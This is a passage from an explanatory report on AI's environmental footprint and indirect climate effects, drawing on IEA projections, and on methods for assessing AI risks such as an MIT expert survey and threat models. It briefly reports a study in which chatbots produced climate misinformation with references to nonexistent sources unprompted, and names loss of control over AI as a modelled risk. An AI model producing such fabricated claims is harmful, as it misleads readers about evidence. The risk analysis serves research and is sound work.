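| All data centres | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |
| AI-focused data centres | About 150 TWh | 465 TWh |
| World electricity use | 28,200 TWh | 33,600 TWh |
| Data centres' share of world use | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| AI-focused share of data centre use | About 31% | 49% |

AI-focused data centres account for about two-thirds of the projected growth. The IEA defines them as sites with large numbers of specialised AI chips. Some AI also runs on ordinary servers, and AI chips sometimes do other work, so the split only approximates how much electricity AI uses.

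The emissions projections have risen faster than those for electricity. In April 2025 the IEA expected data centres to emit 300 million tonnes a year by 2035. A year later it raised this to about 350 million tonnes, or roughly 2% of the global power sector's emissions. In November 2026 its annual outlook projected that by 2030 data centres' electricity use would double to about 1,000 TWh and their emissions would rise by 70% (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). A 70% rise from 180 million tonnes would bring emissions to about 306 million tonnes in 2030, slightly above the level the IEA first projected for 2035.

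If electricity use doubles and emissions rise by 70%, average carbon intensity falls by only 15%. The main reason, according to Kitson, is that much of the electricity is expected to come from fossil fuels. The IEA expects gas to supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres in 2030, and coal to supply nearly half of the electricity for China's AI data centres. In the EU, renewables would supply about 70%. If coal emits about 950 grams per kWh, gas emits about 450, and the rest of the supply is carbon-free, a kilowatt-hour would cause about 475 grams of emissions in China and 270 in the United States. A data centre's location can therefore affect its emissions as much as the efficiency of its chips.

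### Why electricity use rises while each task needs less

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Chips do 30–40% more work per unit of energy each year. Together these account for a nearly fourfold improvement a year, so the rest must come from other changes, such as using smaller specialised models and processing many requests at once.

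Despite these savings, electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. People used AI more, partly because it became cheaper (a rebound effect), and they gave it more demanding work. The IEA estimated how much electricity the main chips use for one request:

| Type of request | Watt-hours |
|---|---|
| Text from a medium-sized model | 0.05 |
| Text from a large model | 0.31 |
| Text from a medium-sized model that reasons step by step | 7.6 |
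| A multi-step task by an AI agent | 1.14 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 50 |

AI's total electricity use can rise even as simple requests become more efficient, because reasoning agents use much more electricity per request. Suppose people make 1,000 simple requests at 0.3 watt-hours each, using 300 watt-hours. A year later, each simple request needs a tenth as much, but people give 10 of the 1,000 requests to reasoning agents. The 990 simple requests use about 30 watt-hours and the 10 agents use 500 in total, so electricity use rises by about three-quarters. Agents are becoming more efficient too, but they can run all day without anyone waiting for an answer.

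Chatbot conversations alone cannot account for the growth in electricity use. Even at a high estimate of 1 watt-hour per request, 10 billion requests a day would use 3.65 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use. The rest of AI's electricity goes to training, video, agents and business software, but AI companies do not publish a breakdown. The IEA therefore bases its projections on how many servers manufacturers expect to ship.

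### Are the projections too low or too high?

Recent growth is the simplest reason to think these projections are too low. The IEA's April projection for 2030 requires data centre electricity use to grow by 14% a year, compared with 17% in 2025. For AI-focused data centres, it requires growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. Schön and colleagues cite a McKinsey estimate that data centre demand will grow by 19–22% a year. Growth at that rate from 2025 would bring data centre use to about 1,160–1,310 TWh in 2030.

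The supply of chips would also allow electricity use to exceed the IEA's projection. The IEA cites analysts who think that memory makers can supply enough for at most 25 gigawatts (GW) of AI servers a year through 2027, and says its main projection assumes additions at broadly that rate. Two years of such additions would total 50 GW, which would use 438 TWh a year before cooling if the servers ran constantly at full power. That is almost as much as the IEA's entire projected increase by 2030. The projection can be right only if many servers run well below full power or replace older ones. The first assumption could prove wrong if AI agents keep servers busy through the night.

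However, the industry also faces shortages that money cannot fix quickly. A new memory-chip factory takes about two years to start production. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, gas turbines about five, and grid connections five to ten in many places. In the second quarter of 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed 20 American data centre projects worth $98 billion. The conflict in the Middle East has also cut supplies of helium, which chip factories need for cooling. The IEA estimates that data centres will need $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030. Lenders may stop providing it if AI revenue disappoints.

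Lists of planned projects are poor evidence for either view. By January 2026, companies had asked to connect more than 230 GW of large loads, mostly data centres, to the Texas grid, whose record demand is about 85 GW, but many of those projects will never be built.

These shortages make a total far above 1,000 TWh in 2030 unlikely, and the IEA has brought its high-growth scenario closer to its main one for the next few years. Higher growth is more plausible after 2030, because factories and grid connections will have had time to catch up. The November revision from 950 to about 1,000 TWh also suggests that forecasts so far have been too low.

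### Gas turbines beside data centres

Some American data centre developers plan to generate their own electricity from gas because a grid connection would take years. The IEA thinks data centres may have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030. If it ran constantly, this capacity would produce 131 to 237 TWh a year and, at 450 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, emit 59 to 106 million tonnes.

Actual emissions would probably be lower. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site plant needs 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. If the 15 to 27 GW includes those spare generators, emissions would be about 35 to 82 million tonnes. Leaks of methane, a strong greenhouse gas, from wells and pipelines would add to the warming.

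How much of these emissions is extra depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the data centres would have used grid electricity that was 60% from similar gas plants and 40% carbon-free, only 40% of the emissions would be extra. If they would have had to wait for a grid connection, all of the emissions in the years they would have waited would be extra.

Developers have proposed far more on-site power for data centres than they are building. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) puts planned on-site gas projects for American data centres at 47 GW. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article by a reviewer of the IEA's 2025 report, puts total proposed on-site power at 70 GW, with only 5.6 GW under construction. Given the five-year wait for turbines, the upper end of the IEA's range looks hard to reach by 2030.

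### How much warming?

Warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, at about 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. If data centres emitted 0.35 billion tonnes a year for 25 years:

0.35 × 25 = 8.75 billion tonnes

8.75 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45 = 0.004 °C

The world currently emits that much in about two and a half months. It is on course for at least 2.4 °C of warming this century, according to *IEA* (Evans, 2026), an article on the agency's November outlook. Data centres would therefore contribute about 1/600 of that warming, and AI might account for half of their contribution or somewhat more.

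The emissions still matter despite being a small share of the world total, since the same is true of almost any single industry or city. Evans also reports that global emissions may have peaked in 2025, and growth in data centres makes it harder for global emissions to fall. But even if the IEA's figure for 2035 were three times too low, the warming over 25 years would be only about 0.012 °C.

To test whether AI could ever affect the climate much more, suppose data centres used 95,000 TWh of electricity a year, 100 times the IEA's April projection for 2030. That is almost three times what the whole world will use in 2030. Data centres would reach it around 2064 if their electricity use kept growing at the IEA's projected rate of 14% a year.

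Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat. Spread over a year, 95,000 TWh is an average of 10.8 trillion watts. The Earth's surface is about 510 trillion square metres, so the waste heat would be 0.02 watts per square metre. The carbon dioxide that people have added to the air already traps more than 2 watts per square metre, about a hundred times as much. If fuel-burning power stations supplied the electricity, their own waste heat could bring the total to about 0.05 watts per square metre. Unlike carbon dioxide, which stays in the air, waste heat also stops when the machines are switched off. Waste heat from a large site could still noticeably warm its surroundings.

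The emissions would depend almost entirely on the power source. The low-carbon row in the table assumes 30 grams of emissions per kWh, mostly from building the power plants.

| Case, lasting 25 years | Emissions per year | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| The IEA's 2035 projection | 0.35 billion tonnes | 0.004 °C |
| 95,000 TWh a year from low-carbon sources | 2.9 billion tonnes | 0.03 °C |
| 95,000 TWh a year from gas | 43 billion tonnes | 0.5 °C |

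The gas case would roughly double the world's current emissions. The IEA's projections are all far lower, but the case shows why the choice of power stations would matter far more than waste heat if AI kept growing for decades.

### Water and local air pollution

Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, but the effects of water use and air pollution are local. Data centres evaporate water to cool their servers, and many of the power stations that supply them use water too. Training GPT-3 used an estimated 5.4 million litres, of which 700,000 were for cooling on site.

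Estimates of the water used by a single request differ mainly in what they include. Google reports 0.26 millilitres for a typical text request, counting only cooling water at the data centre. Mistral reports 45 millilitres for a 400-token response, including indirect uses. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion requests a day in 2025. At that volume, the lower figure would come to 650,000 litres a day and the higher one to about 113 million. For comparison, one large chip factory can use 38 million litres a day.

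Using the same amount of water does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one, so a global total is little help in judging the effect on a particular town. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that residents of Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centres, protested against the industry's water use in February 2026. Cooling systems that recirculate their water use less of it, but they often need more electricity.

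Gas turbines and diesel backup generators also emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog and fine particles that damage the heart and lungs. The harm depends on how many people live downwind, how often the generators run and what filters they have. Kauf reports that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres American companies are building are within 65 kilometres of a city with at least 100,000 residents. On-site gas plants run every day, so they are likely to be a bigger concern for those cities than backup generators.

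## AI's indirect effects on the climate

AI could change emissions far more through its uses than through data centres. A 1% change in the world's other carbon dioxide emissions would be about 414 million tonnes a year, more than the 350 million tonnes that the IEA projects for all data centres in 2035. AI could lower emissions by planning shorter delivery routes that save fuel, or raise them by finding more oil to burn.

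### A framework for indirect harm

In their December 2025 assessment for the German Informatics Society, Schön and colleagues describe how indirect harm arises at three levels.

| Level | What it covers | Example from oil and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Structural conditions | Concentrated power, weak governance, market pressure, opacity | Technology companies leave their services to oil producers out of their climate targets |
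| Amplifying mechanisms | Rebound effects, dependence on past choices, AI built into infrastructure, competing objectives, biased data, misinformation, excessive faith in technology | AI makes extraction cheaper, which keeps oil competitive for longer |
| Resulting harms | Physical damage, loss of local knowledge, less resilient societies and ecosystems | More drilling and a slower move away from fossil fuels |

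The levels also feed back into one another. For example, AI-targeted advertising can increase sales, and companies can spend the extra profit on better targeting.

The assessment is based on a narrative literature review, in which researchers choose sources by judgement rather than by a fixed protocol. One author selected the sources, mostly from English-language work. The team also interviewed six experts, two each on agriculture, oil and gas, and waste management. Schön and colleagues describe the interviews as illustrations, not evidence of how common a problem is. They deliberately focus on risks and acknowledge that the result may seem pessimistic. The framework is a good checklist of what could go wrong, but it does not estimate how large the effects are, so it cannot show whether the harms exceed the benefits.

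*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a literature review, found that studies of particular applications often report better environmental performance by firms, while research on economy-wide effects is limited and mostly conceptual. Benefits inside one factory are easier to measure than extra consumption spread across an economy. Even the factory studies often rely on indirect measures of AI use, which makes it hard to establish whether AI caused the improvements.

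### Rebound effects

Suppose AI cuts the energy needed for each delivery trip by 20%, and cheaper deliveries lead customers to order 10% more of them. Total energy use is then:

0.80 × 1.10 = 0.88

If energy use per trip falls by 20% but the number of trips rises by 10%, total energy use falls by only 12%, so the rebound cancels 40% of the expected saving. A 25% rise in trips would cancel all of it (0.80 × 1.25 = 1), and any larger rise would increase energy use. The economist William Jevons described this outcome in 1865, when more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

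*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) lists an efficiency improvement and elastic demand as the two conditions for a direct rebound. Demand is elastic when a 1% fall in price raises consumption by more than 1%. Total energy use rises only if demand responds that strongly, but a weaker response still cancels part of the saving. Demand for computing seems to be elastic. According to *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence* (2026), Google cut the energy used by a typical Gemini text prompt 33-fold in a year, but still expects rising energy demand to make its emissions harder to reduce.

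Energy use in transport is less likely to rebound that far, because fuel is only part of the price. If fuel makes up 30% of the cost of a delivery, using 20% less of it lowers the total cost by 6%. Customers would have to order 25% more deliveries to cancel out the fuel saving, and few would do so for a 6% price cut. But AI can also free up travel time. A self-driving car lets a commuter work or sleep on the way, which could encourage people to live further from their jobs even if fuel costs the same.

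The rebound can also appear elsewhere. For example, a household that saves money on fuel may spend it on a flight. One of the waste experts described a pessimistic view of AI-assisted recycling, in which manufacturers use the recovered material on top of all the new material they can get. These indirect effects are harder to trace, and the balance probably differs between industries, as *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) found.

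### Faster economic growth

AI could increase energy use by raising incomes, even if it made no energy service cheaper. People with higher incomes tend to buy more goods, travel more and heat or cool larger homes. The IEA used OECD estimates of AI's economic effects in its energy models. In the resulting projections, AI would raise world economic output by 1.3–3.8% above the baseline by 2035 and energy demand by 0.9–2.6%, or 6 to 19 exajoules (1 EJ is about 278 TWh). The IEA's summary gives the increase in energy demand as 1–4%, which looks more like the rounded figure for output.

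The OECD expects the output gains from AI mainly in rich countries and in services such as finance and software, so each 1% of extra output would raise energy demand by only about 0.7%. In advanced economies, energy use per person has fallen by 15% since the mid-2000s while output per person has grown by a quarter. At the upper end of the range, AI-driven growth would still cancel the fall in total energy demand that the IEA otherwise expects in those countries by 2035.

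The growth estimate is the weakest part of this calculation. The OECD starts from experiments on how much AI helps with individual tasks, and the experiments the IEA lists date from 2023 to 2025, when models were much less capable. Forecasts also vary widely. The IEA cites one economist who expects AI to add at most 1.6% to output in total over ten years, and a scenario by Korinek and Suh in which artificial general intelligence raises output by 18% a year.

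### Cheaper oil and gas

Oil and gas companies use AI to find deposits, run wells and refineries, and detect methane leaks. Leak detection helps the climate, but both experts whom Schön and colleagues interviewed thought AI would mostly increase extraction. One, a petroleum engineer, said that AI had picked three drilling sites for India's state-owned Oil and Natural Gas Corporation and that all three wells were productive. The other, a specialist in climate technology policy, worried mainly that AI would keep fossil fuel companies competitive for longer.

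Three successful wells are weak evidence of AI's effect, because nobody reports how many successful wells the company's geologists would have drilled without it. Extra oil from one producer may also replace oil from another. World emissions rise only if the price falls enough for people to burn more oil. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) describes this price effect.

A hypothetical price change shows how large that effect could be. If AI lowered the world oil price by 5%, and each 1% fall in price raised consumption by 0.2%, the world would use 1% more oil. It uses about 100 million barrels a day, and burning each barrel emits about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The increase would therefore be:

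1 million barrels × 365 days × 0.43 tonnes = 157 million tonnes a year

That is close to the IEA's 2025 estimate for all the world's data centres, so even a modest fall in the price of oil could matter as much as the electricity AI uses. Nobody has measured how much AI has lowered the price. The effect of cheaper gas is less clear, since gas can replace coal as well as wind and solar power.

### Investments that last for decades

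A gas plant built for a data centre will probably outlast several generations of chips. Running at 60% of capacity, a 1,000 MW plant emits about 2.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 71 million tonnes over 30 years.

Once a gas plant is built, clean power has to be much cheaper to displace it. Suppose gas power costs $60 per megawatt-hour, of which $35 is for fuel and maintenance and the rest for construction. Clean power at $50 would be cheaper than power from a new gas plant. But the owner of an existing plant has already paid for construction, and gains by running it whenever electricity sells for more than $35. Schön and colleagues call this path dependence, and reserve "lock-in" for cases where an earlier choice effectively rules out the alternatives.

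One oil and gas expert saw a possible cycle in which AI helps companies produce gas and AI data centres become major customers for it. Lasting demand from data centres can also favour clean energy. By the end of 2025, data centre companies had agreements linked to 45 GW of planned small nuclear reactors, up from 25 GW a year earlier, according to the IEA. These companies have also become early customers for advanced geothermal power and long-duration batteries. Most of the reactors may never be built, and the IEA expects the first ones only around 2030. If they succeed, other industries could buy a cheaper, proven design.

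### Public debate about climate

AI might also weaken support for climate policy. Generative models make it cheap to produce fake scientific reports, target particular groups of voters with climate denial and run accounts that create the appearance of majority support. Schön and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which chatbots produced climate misinformation without being asked to, including references to nonexistent sources. The chatbots also favoured incremental solutions and blamed investors less often than governments or individuals. These last two findings are harder to judge because reasonable people disagree about who is responsible and how radical climate policy should be.

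Governments may also delay climate action because they expect AI to solve climate change later. Schön and colleagues treat this as a moral hazard, meaning that people take less care to avoid causing a harm when they expect to be protected from it. The concern is plausible, but they give no example of a government that dropped a climate policy for this reason.

AI can also improve public debate about climate policy. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that used machine learning to search about 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries for those that had cut emissions most. AI's effect on emissions through public debate is perhaps its most uncertain indirect effect, because researchers would have to measure how AI changes opinions, how opinions change policy and how policy changes emissions.

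### How much energy could AI save?

The IEA estimates that existing uses of AI could save 13.5 EJ of energy a year by 2035. This is more than Indonesia uses today and about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, meaning energy delivered to homes, vehicles and businesses. In eight European countries, for example, AI adjusts heating and cooling in 250,000 buildings and can reduce electricity demand by 2 GW when the grid is short of power. A steelmaker in Brazil saves fuel by using AI to predict conditions in a blast furnace.

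The IEA reached its total by extending such cases to whole industries, so the total is an estimate of what is possible, not a forecast. Companies that volunteer for a trial may have better data and more to gain than the rest. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was their biggest obstacle. Many also lack the data, as only 43% of the world's electricity meters are smart meters. Many regulated utilities earn a return on the equipment they buy, so they have a reason to prefer new power lines to software that would make better use of existing ones.

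Stern and colleagues are more optimistic. They estimate that by 2035 AI could cut annual emissions in three sectors alone by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that also counts other greenhouse gases.

| Sector | Assumed effect of AI | Annual cut by 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Existing solar and wind capacity produces up to 20% more | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Alternative proteins reach 18–33% of the market, or 27–50% in the most ambitious case, instead of 8–14% | 0.9–3.0 |
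| Cars and other light vehicles | More shared trips and cheaper electric cars | 0.5–0.6 |

The study puts emissions from all data centres and AI at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, well below the savings, but some of its assumptions are doubtful. AI can help grids use wind power that they would otherwise waste, but it can't increase the amount of wind, so a 20% gain worldwide looks hard to reach. Winning half the meat and dairy market in under a decade also looks difficult, even if AI finds proteins that taste better. The study estimates adoption by scoring each product on cost, appeal and ease of access, then matching the scores to the growth curves of earlier technologies, so its results depend heavily on those scores.

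Much smaller savings would offset the emissions from AI's own electricity use. A ninth of the lower estimate would match the IEA's projection for data centre emissions in 2035. Singh (2026) likewise concludes in *The Energy and AI Nexus*, an IEA presentation, that AI-enabled reductions could outweigh data centre emissions of up to 500 million tonnes if the barriers are overcome. But Stern and colleagues exclude rebound effects and anything AI does for high-emission industries, so their comparison covers the gains from helpful uses and the electricity for all uses, but not the damage from harmful uses.

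Most of the AI that saves energy is different from the AI that drives data centre growth. The IEA notes that software for managing factories or grids usually relies on small specialised models, which need many orders of magnitude less energy than frontier models. Society could therefore get much of the energy saving without most of the growth in data centres, but that growth could also happen without the saving. The saving and the growth may become harder to separate as frontier models design materials or write the control software.

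### Why even the sign of the net effect is unknown

The IEA's headline figures are a 1–4% increase in energy demand from growth and a 3% saving from efficiency, but they can't be compared directly because they have different baselines. The 3% is a share of final consumption, while the 1–4% is a share of total energy demand, which also includes the energy that power stations lose when they turn fuel into electricity. The IEA's figures imply total demand of roughly 700 EJ, so the efficiency saving of 13.5 EJ is about 1.9% of the total.

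Measuring in exajoules avoids part of this problem. The table also includes the IEA's ranges for 2035, such as 700 to 1,700 TWh for data centre electricity use, up from about 500 TWh today.

| Energy per year in 2035 (EJ) | Low growth, full savings | High growth, full savings | High growth, no savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven economic growth | +6.0 | +19.0 | +19.0 |
| Extra data centre electricity | +0.7 | +4.3 | +4.3 |
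| Efficiency savings | −13.5 | −13.5 | 0 |
| Total | −6.8 | +9.8 | +23.3 |

The table shows that the total can be negative or positive even if every saving materialises, but it is not good enough to estimate the total. The IEA warns against simply adding its estimates in this way, because they differ in scope and reliability. For example, the data centre figures rest on equipment shipments and known projects, while the growth figures rest on economic models that give different results. The total may also count some effects twice, since cheaper energy is one source of economic growth. And saving an exajoule of electricity from a coal plant can save two or more exajoules of fuel.

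The effect on emissions depends on the source of the energy, so even a reliable estimate of total energy use would not be enough to determine it. The IEA concludes that energy policy and technology will affect demand much more than AI-driven growth will.

### Explosive growth under weak and strong climate policy

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a widely used model of how the economy and the climate affect each other. Without AI's effects, growth in output per person would slow to 1.8% a year. In the modest case, AI's effect resembles that of earlier information technology, and output per person grows by about 2.1% a year. In the fast case, its effect resembles that of an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% a year by 2100.

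The table gives emissions in 2100 under weak climate policy, with a carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year. The savings are the amounts needed to reach the published totals.

| Billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100 | Modest growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Added by computing | +9.9 | +40.4 |
| Added by growth in the wider economy | +12.8 | +21.2 |
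| Saved by using AI | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| Total | 76.2 | 111.1 |

In the model, AI adds 0.1 °C of warming by 2100 in the modest case and 0.8 °C in the fast case, which brings total warming to 4.2 °C. The resulting climate costs in the fast case cancel about a quarter of AI's economic benefits. They cancel only about 1% under the model's optimal carbon tax, which reaches $557 a tonne by 2100 and brings emissions to net zero. Strong climate policy also makes investment in AI more worthwhile, because climate damage would otherwise reduce its returns.

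The weak-policy results look too pessimistic. In their baseline, emissions rise to 61.8 billion tonnes, while the IEA thinks world emissions may already have peaked. In the fast case, computing emits almost as much as the world does now. Emitting that much would take about 90,000 TWh of gas-fired electricity a year, and an economy rich enough to build that many data centres would probably find cleaner ways to power them. The contrast between weak and strong policy is more credible than either warming figure.

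Growth of 4.1% is also far from explosive, since output would take about 17 years to double. In the 18% scenario the IEA cites, output doubles about every four years. The next table is a rough calculation of what that could mean over a decade. Under weak policy, emissions per dollar of output fall by 2% a year, roughly the recent pace. Under strong policy, governments cut total emissions by 5% a year however fast the economy grows.

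| Next ten years | Carbon dioxide (billion tonnes) | Added warming |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions stay at today's level | 416 | 0.19 °C |
| 18% growth, weak policy | 1,010 | 0.45 °C |
| 18% growth, strong policy | 317 | 0.14 °C |

Under weak policy, global emissions would more than quadruple by the tenth year. Oil wells, coal mines and gas pipelines could hardly expand that fast, so fuel shortages would probably limit emissions before then. Solar panels are easier to mass-produce, and robots that could sustain 18% growth could also build them. But without strong policy, companies would have little reason to leave the remaining fossil fuels in the ground.

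Strong policy would need emissions per dollar of output to fall by about 20% a year, much faster than any large economy has managed for long. But the world could also afford to spend far more on the problem. Removing 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air at $200 a tonne would cost $8 trillion, about 7% of the world's current annual output. After ten years of 18% growth, it would cost between 1% and 2% of annual output. Explosive growth would therefore make climate change easier to cause but also more affordable to prevent, and the outcome would depend on whether governments could act quickly enough.

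### Heatwaves strain grids and data centres together

Climate change makes heatwaves hotter and more frequent, and a heatwave strains a power grid in several ways at once. Demand rises as people turn up their air conditioning. Gas turbines produce less power because hot air is thinner, and some power stations must cut output when rivers are too warm or too low to cool them. Power lines can safely carry less current. Heatwaves often cover a whole region, so neighbouring grids may have little power to spare.

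Data centres also use more power in the same hours, because they need more cooling in hot weather. Suppose a region's data centres use 10,000 MW for computing and normally another 20% for cooling and other equipment. If that 20% rises to 35% on a very hot day, the data centres need another 1,500 MW. In the earlier example of a record heatwave, the grid was already 2,500 MW short. If the forecast also missed the extra cooling, the shortfall would rise to 4,000 MW.

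The IEA's regional averages are consistent with data centres needing more electricity for cooling in hotter climates, though they don't prove it. In 2025, cooling and other overheads added 88% to the electricity used by data centre computers in the Middle East, compared with 30% in North America. But they added 42% in Europe, which is not hotter than North America, so the age and size of the buildings must matter too.

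Heat can also shut down data centres. On 19 July 2022, when temperatures in London reached about 40 °C, both data centres serving Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals failed and staff had to work on paper. If many large data centres lost their cooling and shut down together, demand on the grid would drop suddenly, soon after a power shortage. Evaporative cooling also needs the most water in hot weather, when drought may already be limiting supplies.

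Data centres could relieve the grid by drawing less power from it when it is most strained. The IEA calculates that current grids could absorb all the data centre capacity it expects by 2035 if the sites were flexible for 0.1–1% of the year, or about 9 to 88 hours. They could run on batteries, delay some computing or move it to a cooler region. They could also cut back on cooling, but this is riskiest during a heatwave. Diesel generators would help too, but they would pollute air that is often already unhealthy in hot, still weather. Operators have financial reasons not to interrupt computing, since their contracts may penalise it and idle chips cost far more than the electricity they save.

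## Methods for anticipating risks with no track record

No cyberattack has done $100 billion of damage to a power grid, and no heatwave has shut down all of a region's data centres at once. Analysts cannot count past cases to estimate how likely such events are, so they use other methods.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert elicitation | Specialists' judgements | Probabilities or rankings |
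| Threat modelling | Knowledge of how a system works and fails | A step-by-step pathway from cause to harm |
| Capability testing | Tasks for an AI model | A score to compare with a threshold |
| Near-miss reporting | Records of failures that stopped short of disaster | Weak points and rough failure rates |
| Horizon scanning | Papers, news and workshops | A list of possible risks |
| Crisis exercises | An invented emergency, and the people who would handle a real one | Gaps in plans |

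### The MIT survey of experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. The researchers, mostly at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's scores and reasons, and then answer again. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions to take part. About 45% worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies.

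For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by late 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage of another kind. They did this for two scenarios, a "business as usual" one with no new precautions against AI risks and one in which governments and organisations take "pragmatic", cost-effective steps. They also rated how vulnerable 14 industries and seven groups, such as AI developers and users, are to each of these risks, and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. Every expert also chose three top concerns from the full list of risks.

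| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% |

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%, including inequality and unemployment at 11%, and all 24 stayed at or above 5%. The experts considered AI users and the public most vulnerable, and held governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible. Among industries, they rated information (which includes telecoms and data processing), finance and national security as the most vulnerable.

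MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) notes that these probabilities cannot simply be combined, because the categories overlap. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they all described the same few scenarios, that chance might be little more than 20%.

### Where infrastructure attacks and environmental harm rank

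The survey does not rank attacks on infrastructure separately. It includes them in "weapons and cyberattacks", which had the second-highest chance of catastrophe and was the most common top concern, chosen by 26.8% of experts. But that category also includes biological and autonomous weapons, so an expert who feared a pandemic and one who feared a blackout could have given the same answer. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the industry ratings also group power and water utilities with shops and transport.

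The severity scale works poorly for blackouts. Its example of a catastrophic infrastructure failure is several countries without power, which could describe the Iberian blackout of April 2025, even though operators restored the grid within a day. MIT FutureTech says experts had to use the highest level that applied to any type of harm, so a short international blackout could get the same rating as a million deaths. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, a range that would include many attacks above GovAI's proposed $10 billion threshold.

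Environmental harm was outside the top five risks for average severity but had one of the higher chances of catastrophe. The 17% figure warrants some caution because it comes from PPC Land, a trade publication whose list of the experts' top concerns does not match the study's. Only 34 panellists had expertise in this risk, the fewest for any of the 24 risks. If they disagreed as much as the 84 with expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way.

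It is also unclear which environmental damage the experts counted. Based on the IEA's figures, data centres might emit about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the five years. At an illustrative $200 of eventual damage per tonne, that is $240 billion, and AI's share might be around $100 billion. Almost all of this damage would occur after 2030. An expert who counted all the eventual damage from emissions up to 2030 could therefore put AI's emissions near the catastrophic level, while one who counted only the damage that occurs by 2030 would put them far below it.

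Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who agree to take surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) also tend to give extreme events lower probabilities than specialists do. The survey is good evidence that specialists take AI-assisted attacks seriously, but it does not measure the chance of a long blackout.

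### Pathways from cause to harm

A threat model describes how a harm would happen, so other people can check each step. Chin builds threat models covering six risks, which are weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, sudloss of control over AI, gradual loss of control over AI, environmental harm, and geopolitical conflict. Each model divides the pathway to harm into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For cyber offence, the hazard is a model with hacking skills, the event is an attack, and one consequence is damage to critical infrastructure. For environmental harm, the hazard is energy-intensive data centres that increase the use of high-carbon power. This pathway has no single event because the harm builds up continuously.

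The pathways show where precautions could work. Developers can limit a model's hacking skills, utilities can strengthen their defences, and emergency planners can reduce the damage from a successful attack. For emissions, the options include more efficient training, clean power and removing carbon dioxide from the air.

Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Cyber offence | Environmental harm |
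|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause harm? | Yes | No |
| Competency | Does the AI do harm by succeeding or by failing? | Succeeding | Varies |
| Entity | Do people or AI systems cause it? | Varies | Varies |
| Polarity | Does it come from one agent or several interacting? | One | Varies |
| Linearity | Is the path direct, or does it involve feedback and cascades? | Direct | Direct |
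| Reach | Does the harm spread to people outside the activity? | No | Yes |
| Order | Is the harm an immediate effect or a knock-on effect? | Immediate | Immediate |

Some of these labels do not suit infrastructure. A cyberattack that blacks out a city is neither "direct" nor "contained", because it harms millions of bystanders and may set off failures in other systems. "Direct" fits the emissions from a data centre's electricity, but not rebound effects.

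The risk of data centres disconnecting at the same time does not match any of the six profiles. Nobody intends the harm, several companies' equipment interacts, the failure can cascade, and bystanders suffer the immediate effects. Chin chose risks that people already discuss often and acknowledges that the list is incomplete. The paper gives no probabilities, so it can help readers decide where to act but not which risk to tackle first.

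RAND, an American research organisation, considered AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes in its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024). It concluded that AI can amplify other catastrophic risks and could also destabilise economies, governments and critical infrastructure. These findings suggest that analysts building a threat model can use existing records for the later steps, such as how a blackout spreads, and speculate only about what AI adds.

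### A chain of conditional probabilities

Putting a probability on each step turns a pathway into an estimate. The numbers here are only illustrative:

- There is a 20% chance in a given year that a capable group tries to cause a national blackout.
- If it tries, there is a 10% chance that it gains control of enough equipment.
- If it gains control, there is a 5% chance that it keeps the power off for a week.

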